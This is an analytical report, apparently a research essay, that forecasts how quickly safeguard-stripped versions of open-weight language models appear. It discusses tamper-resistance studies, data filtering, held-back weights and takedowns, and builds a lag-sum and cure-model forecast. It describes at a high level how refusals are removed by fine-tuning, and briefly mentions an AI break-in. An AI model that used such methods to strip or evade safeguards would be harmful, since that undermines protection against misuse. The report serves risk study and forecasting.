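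Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in these experiments, which had no chat training. The limited evidence on scale is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford showing that filtering reduced larger models' ability in the filtered subject more than smaller models', although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a developer could restore the missing content fairly efficiently, but that this would still be quite expensive for an adversary.

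Developers may be able to do more than filter training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. While training a model on filtered data, they also repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone did. If good data is what attackers lack, the need for more text could matter more than the extra computing time.

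Moonshot's reported removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a much weaker safeguard than filtering pre-training data. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company cut the data before releasing the weights, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports reduced offensive abilities. But according to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it had already learned whatever K3 learned in pre-training, and Glarou and Jaggi note that people can rapidly undo later attempts to remove knowledge. K3 also remains available, so anyone who finds the new model too limited can keep using the old one, as most users did when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0.

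Hacking may be difficult to filter out of training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately improved GLM-5.3's ability to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Filtering documents would not remove a skill a model gained through practice.

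### Training to resist tampering

Some safeguard developers accept that a model will have dangerous knowledge and try to train it so that its refusals survive later changes. The study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI is the broadest test of this idea. It tested 21 models, mostly different sizes and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and none had more than about 8 billion parameters. The University of Waterloo describes the models as among the most popular, although five were research versions of one Llama model with added protection.

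Hossain and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

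The best of the five protected versions lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected model. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose to download such a model, so it is unlikely to replace the unprotected one.

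The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and most made almost no difference. When they weakened the attack and tuned the defences against it, one defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the tuned defences they tried kept the score below 0.82. Training of this kind might therefore stop a weak attempt, but one determined person could still publish a copy without safeguards.

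Such defences might also reduce the accidental loss of safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.35, and one of the defences lowered it to 0.26. Some ordinary fine-tunes must therefore have weaker safeguards than their base models, even though their makers didn't intend this.

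The study shows that people can remove these protections, but not how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred. A developer's own figure for tamper resistance is therefore a poor basis for predicting how long removal will take.

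### Damage from the removal

Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. When Hossain and colleagues selected versions of Qwen3-8B only for compliance, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 per cent to as low as 18 per cent. But a more careful person can avoid most of this damage. The main results included only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their original score, which for Qwen3-8B means scoring at least 53 per cent.

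A model could keep its score on MMLU-Pro and still get worse at something else, although when that score fell by at least a tenth, scores on tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions usually fell too. Small losses also add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it has a 67 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 95 per cent per step, the chance is 36 per cent. A stripped model might therefore answer single questions almost as well as the original but be much worse at planning and carrying out a cyberattack.

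It is unclear whether the largest models suffer more damage. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Under the same attack, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. But 70 billion parameters is far fewer than 2.8 trillion. According to Stokel-Walker, Fasano and colleagues removed GLM-5.3's restrictions and got it to comply with every harmful request in one set of tests. So removal can succeed on a very capable model, although full compliance doesn't show that the altered model was still as good at writing exploits.

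Removing safeguards can damage a model, so the time to the first stripped version can understate the time to a good one. Suppose that one attempt, including a quick test, takes three hours. Somebody who uploads the first version that stops refusing will have it online that afternoon, while somebody who makes 40 attempts on the same machine and keeps the best will need five days. A study that timed only the first upload would record three hours, even if that model was useless for anything difficult.

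Users may not know which version is better, since uploaders rarely publish thorough tests. Even a badly damaged model could have a low refusal rate, like the 7.5 per cent reported for one version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards. For easy requests, such as writing a threatening message, the damaged first version may be good enough.

### Holding back the weights

Delaying the release of a model's weights is the only way to slow the loss of safeguards for a period the developer can set in advance. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, Axios reported. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Moonshot similarly announced K3.1 Pro about 11 days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

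A delay like this gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the model, but it doesn't by itself strengthen the safeguards. A month after GLM-5.3's planned release, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their simulated attacks. Z.ai's schedule also gives a better estimate of how soon people removed the model's safeguards. If the weights came out on 28 August as planned, the version that Hugging Face took down in early October had appeared within about six weeks. Counting from the date of the previous model would allow up to 15 weeks.

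### Takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The version of GLM-5.3 that the company removed in October advertised offensive hacking in its name. Another stripped version by the same publisher was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions, as were models from other publishers that advertised similar uses. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

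Hugging Face handled an earlier case in much the same way. After a journalist sent the company the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, it deleted some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It didn't ban the prolific uploaders the article had described. If enforcement depends on outsiders finding models and on the models' names, uploaders can avoid it by choosing blander names.

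Even thorough enforcement would not remove copies that people have already saved and can redistribute, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. Hugging Face also hosts more than two repackaged copies for every original model stripped of its safeguards. Deleting the original leaves those copies in place unless Hugging Face looks for them too.

Takedowns could still hinder people who would not strip a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip models on their own, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. The UK AI Security Institute also thinks halting downloads can slow a model's spread. The effect should be greatest for very large models. Anyone can repost a 5-gigabyte file, but few people will store and distribute 1.56 terabytes for strangers, and downloading that much would take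 about 35 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Nobody appears to have measured how long a deleted model takes to reappear, or how many people give up looking.

### Which brake adds the most delay?

The table ranks the brakes by the delay that people have actually observed or tested. It includes slow software support for comparison.

| Brake | Delay shown so far | What it delays |
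|---|---|---|
| Slow software support | About 11 weeks for Qwen3-Next, none for some other models | Use on home computers |
| Holding back the weights | Two weeks planned for GLM-5.3 | Removal and all private use |
| Filtered training data | More than 17 hours of computing on a small model, plus an unknown time to collect data | Recovery of the missing knowledge |
| Training to resist tampering | Minutes, or longer against a weak attempt | Removal of refusals |
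| Very large size | Not measured, but at most 16 days until somebody advertised a stripped Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mainly checking and home use |
| Damage to the model | Not measured | A version that works well |
| Takedowns | Not measured | Access for people who can't strip a model themselves |

Filtering could well slow the loss of safeguards most for the subjects it covers. The 17 hours is how long the researchers kept trying, not how long the protection lasted, and an attacker would also have to find or make a suitable dataset, which the researchers already had. Filtering has this effect only if the developer does it before pre-training and no equally capable unfiltered model is available. Among the factors that haven't been measured, model size probably matters most at present, because the strongest open-weight models are too large to run on home computers even after somebody has stripped their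 safeguards. Cheap hosting of stripped models would remove most of that protection.

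## How can these lags be turned into a forecast?

Suppose a company releases a closed model with a worrying new ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. When will people be able to download a model that has the same ability and no safeguards? The wait, U, is the sum of three lags:

U = C + R + P

C, the capability lag, runs from the closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. R, the removal lag, runs from then until somebody publishes a version with the safeguards removed. P, the packaging lag, is the extra time before the people the forecaster is worried about can run that version.

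If C is 90 days and removal and packaging (R + P) take 1 to 14 days, then U is 91 to 104 days. Removal and packaging make up 1 to 13 per cent of U.

### How long is the capability lag?

Ninety days is near the low end of current estimates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, 175.

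Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that includes the 29 days from the model's release on 4 November to 3 December. R and P already cover those days, so C should be 64. The release date also tightens the earlier estimate of R. Somebody was advertising an unrestricted version of the model by 11 November, so if that version works, R was at most a week.

The research group Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

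Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. AISI trusts the second result less because AISI tested the model on fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or long-term planning.

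The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one from four months earlier. This is the reverse of Epoch AI's figures, which show a longer lag in hacking, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that pattern always holds for open models.

The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets several score thresholds and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Part of that difference may be an error, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run open models in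 ways that slightly lower their scores.

| Source | Ability | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
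| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Researchers also disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. AISI finds that the gap in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an Interconnects article, judges that the overall gap fell to perhaps three to five months with Kimi K3.

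### What the sum implies

If C is Barry's six to seven months, removal and packaging make up 0.5 to 7 per cent of U. Even fully automating safety removal would then bring the date forward by at most two weeks.

The uncertainty in C matters far more than the uncertainty in R + P. Suppose a closed model with a new ability comes out on 1 January 2027, C is between 64 and 213 days, and R + P is between 1 and 14 days. The unguarded open version would then arrive between 7 March and 16 August. Only 13 of the 162 days in that range come from removal and packaging. A forecaster should therefore focus mostly on when the next strong open model will come out and what it will be able to do.

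All the estimates in the table measure back from an open model to the closed model it matched, but a forecast has to cover closed models that no open model has matched yet. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in December 2026 with a score of 368, and the best open model had 337. The lag for a score of 368 is still growing. Leaving out such cases makes C look too short if the unmatched abilities are harder to copy. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which handles releases that nobody has modified yet, can also handle these unmatched scores.

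We can apply the sum to GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, this model can build complete software exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3's weights were due for release on 28 August, 143 days later. R was at most about six weeks, but the model's safeguards were so easy to get past that many attackers probably didn't have to wait beyond release day.

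### When the sum misleads

Sometimes a model has almost no safeguards to remove. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and biology tasks and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but did it after a few more attempts. R is then zero for that ability, even if nobody publishes a version with the safeguards removed.

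The sum gives too early a date if removing the safeguards damages the ability in question. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If removal halved that length, a figure invented for illustration, attackers would have to wait about four more months on that trend for an open model good enough to make up the loss. That is longer than the 90 days assumed for C.

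An open model can match a closed one on a general index and still lack knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data. C for that subject must then extend until somebody releases an open model that has the knowledge, or trains it back into the filtered one.

P can also be much longer than two weeks for people who rely on home computers. llama.cpp took about 11 weeks to support Qwen3-Next. If C is 90 days and R is one day, an 11-week P would make removal and packaging 46 per cent of U. The largest models won't fit on a home computer whatever the software, so these users must wait for a smaller model with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

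### The chance that one release is stripped

R varies between releases, and some safeguards may never come off. Let π be the chance that a release's safeguards hold for good, and suppose that the other releases lose theirs at a constant daily rate λ. The chance that nobody has published a stripped version after t days is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λt)

Statisticians call this a cure model, because they also use it for medical trials in which some patients never relapse.

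Suppose, using invented inputs, that π is 0.05 and that the releases that do lose their safeguards have a median lag of three days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 3, or about 0.231. After seven days e^(−λt) is 0.198, so S is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.198, or 0.238. About 76 per cent of releases have therefore lost their safeguards by day 7.

| Chance that safeguards hold (π) | Stripped by day 1 | By day 7 | By day 30 | Day by which half are stripped |
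|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 80% | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 76% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 64% | 80% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 40% | 50% | Never quite |

Raising π from 0.05 to 0.2 has little effect on the share of releases stripped on the first day but lowers the share stripped by day 30 by 15 percentage points. For forecasts of a week or less, the median lag matters more than π. With π at 0.05, 94 per cent of releases would be stripped by day 7 if the median were one day, but only 28 per cent if it were 14 days.

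Under the model, if no stripped version of a release has appeared by time t, the chance that the release belongs to the lasting group is π/S(t). With the original inputs, this chance rises from 5 per cent on release day to 21 per cent after a week and 87 per cent after three weeks.

That last figure deserves less confidence, because it assumes that all the other releases have the same short median. Suppose 5 per cent hold for good, 75 per cent have a median of three days and 20 per cent, perhaps obscure models, have a median of 30 days. A release that survives three weeks then has only a 28 per cent chance of being a lasting one, because most survivors are models that nobody has got round to yet.

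Estimating π from experience takes many cases. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI team tampered successfully with all 21 models it tested. Even if those were independent examples of the kind of release in question, π could still be as high as 13 per cent, because at that value there would be a 5 per cent chance of 21 successes in a row. They aren't independent, as five were versions of one Llama model. The team tested whether removal is possible, but π also depends on whether anyone bothers to do it.

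### Choosing comparison cases

A forecaster who wants better inputs than invented ones has to choose past releases that resemble the new one.

Size affects who can run a model, but parameter count is a poor guide for comparing models released several years apart. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year. A model with 8 billion parameters may now attract people who would previously have wanted one ten times larger. Matching models by the hardware they need, and then by their rank among models of their time, is better.

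Architecture mainly affects P. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly uses K3's base, so it is a good comparison for another model built on that base but a poor one for a model with a new kind of layer.

First-week downloads indicate a model's popularity, but a forecast made before release has to use the first-week downloads of the previous model in the series. Gemma 4's reported 90-minute lag should be grouped with the lags of other well-known models that ran on home computers as soon as they were released.

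The type of safeguard matters most when it isn't a trained refusal, because past removals of refusals provide almost no evidence of how soon somebody could restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. Likewise, the 10,000 training steps that filtered models withstood shouldn't raise π for a model that only learned to refuse.

It also helps to start from a list compiled for another purpose, because searching for known removals finds only the releases that people stripped. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert, 2026), has a timeline of 18 key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026. But strict matching soon leaves too few cases. For example, matching on 2026 releases leaves only four, all from Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Even if all four had lost their safeguards, π could be as high as 53 per cent, by the same reasoning as before. It is usually better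 to match more loosely, which gives more cases, and put extra weight on the closest ones.

Image models are a poor guide to language models, even though the communities that modify image models are well documented. Most of the image data concern style and character adapters, each of which needs its own training pictures, whereas people can remove refusals from many language models with much the same method. Image users could also be content with an old base model if they liked its look, but someone who wants a language model for hacking gains little from an old one with poor hacking ability.

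The safeguards also differ. Few people restored explicit content to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which is useful evidence about filtered training data when an unfiltered alternative exists, but does not show that refusals last for months.

### What should change the forecast

| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| Testers get past the refusals with simple requests | Set R to zero for that ability |
| The developer filtered the subject out before pre-training | Raise π for that subject, unless an equally good unfiltered model is available |
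| Stripped versions do much worse on long tasks | Add the wait for a stronger open model |
| Common software runs the model on release day | Shorten P |
| Services begin selling access to very large stripped models | Shorten P for people without special hardware |
| Open developers hold weights back, or a government restricts them | Lengthen C, and allow for the chance that no open model appears |
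| Closed developers keep new models private for longer | Treat a falling C with suspicion |

Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If laboratories wait longer before releasing their models, the measured lag gets shorter even though open developers are no faster.

A single case of refusals being removed quickly shouldn't change the forecast much if it already predicted that. A famous small model that kept its refusals for a month would be more informative, provided that people had tried to remove them.

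### Three questions that could be scored

A forecast is easier to improve if it can turn out wrong. These questions cover C, R and P in turn.

1. Will the first open-weight model to score above 337 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index be less than 90 days behind the best public closed models on the day its weights come out, by Raschka's method?
2. Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai will release new open-weight chat models in 2027. Of the first ten, counting each family once, will at least eight have a working stripped version on a public hub within seven days?
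3. Take the first model those developers release in 2027 with an architecture that llama.cpp can't already run. Will a numbered release of llama.cpp run it within 30 days?

For the first question, two of the five lags Raschka gives in his text were under 90 days, so 40 per cent is a fair starting point. For the third, the known waits for new designs are about 11 weeks for Qwen3-Next and at most six weeks for Kimi K3, which suggests a chance below 50 per cent.

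The second question needs a definition of "working". A version could count as working if it complies with at least 80 per cent of a fixed list of requests and keeps at least 90 per cent of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro. With the invented inputs, each release has a 76 per cent chance of getting such a version. If the releases are independent, the chance that at least eight out of ten get one is 56 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since one good tool could work on all of them, so results near zero or ten are more likely than this calculation suggests.

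The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 76 per cent scores 0.06 if the answer is yes and 0.58 if it is no, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

### What follows for release decisions

If a model's refusals will probably last only days after its weights are released, then releasing the weights in effect also releases a version without them. Some people conclude that developers should remove the safeguards themselves and test the result before deciding whether to release the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card describes such a test. The company trained its larger open model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for high capability.

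Outsiders can test a model before release too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. That is enough time to warn people, but hardly enough to fix anything the testers find.

Staged release would give defenders more time. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Besides holding back GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai at first limited the model's most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model after release.

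Supporters of open models reply that delay and restriction also have drawbacks. Mozilla points to speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and to a phone program that diagnoses cassava disease without a phone signal. AISI, which warns about the risks, also lists benefits such as keeping data private, adapting models to particular jobs and doing safety research that requires the weights. Open models can also help defenders directly. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

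Their other main argument is that a stripped model adds little to what people already have. Puri estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them with models under 30 billion parameters. He cautions that nobody has fully proved such small models are good enough. If they are, another large stripped model adds little to those harms. The argument is weaker for autonomous hacking, where the newest models can do things that older ones can't.

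Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase. If every release made attackers 10 per cent more productive than the one before, each step would look minor, but eight of them would more than double attackers' productivity. It would be fairer to compare each release with what attackers could do at a fixed date, or with what they could do if no developer released the weights of such models. No developer can bring about the second situation alone, so supporters of openness doubt that one company's restraint achieves much. Uren (2026) argues similarly in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones, and that limits on Mythos no longer mattered much.

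Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, tests the argument against events. He had written that if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in their scale. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have happened in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people named "Black October", then followed in late October. Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

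Part of the disagreement is about how many steps lie between an exploit and actual harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. That is an obstacle, but criminals were luring people to such websites long before language models existed.

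The exploits also show why time alone may not protect anyone. C gives defenders with access to the best closed models several months to find flaws, and delaying the release of weights by two weeks adds little. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, and users stay exposed until they receive the update. Faster updates would protect users against attacks made with either stripped open models or closed models, whatever developers decide about releasing weights.
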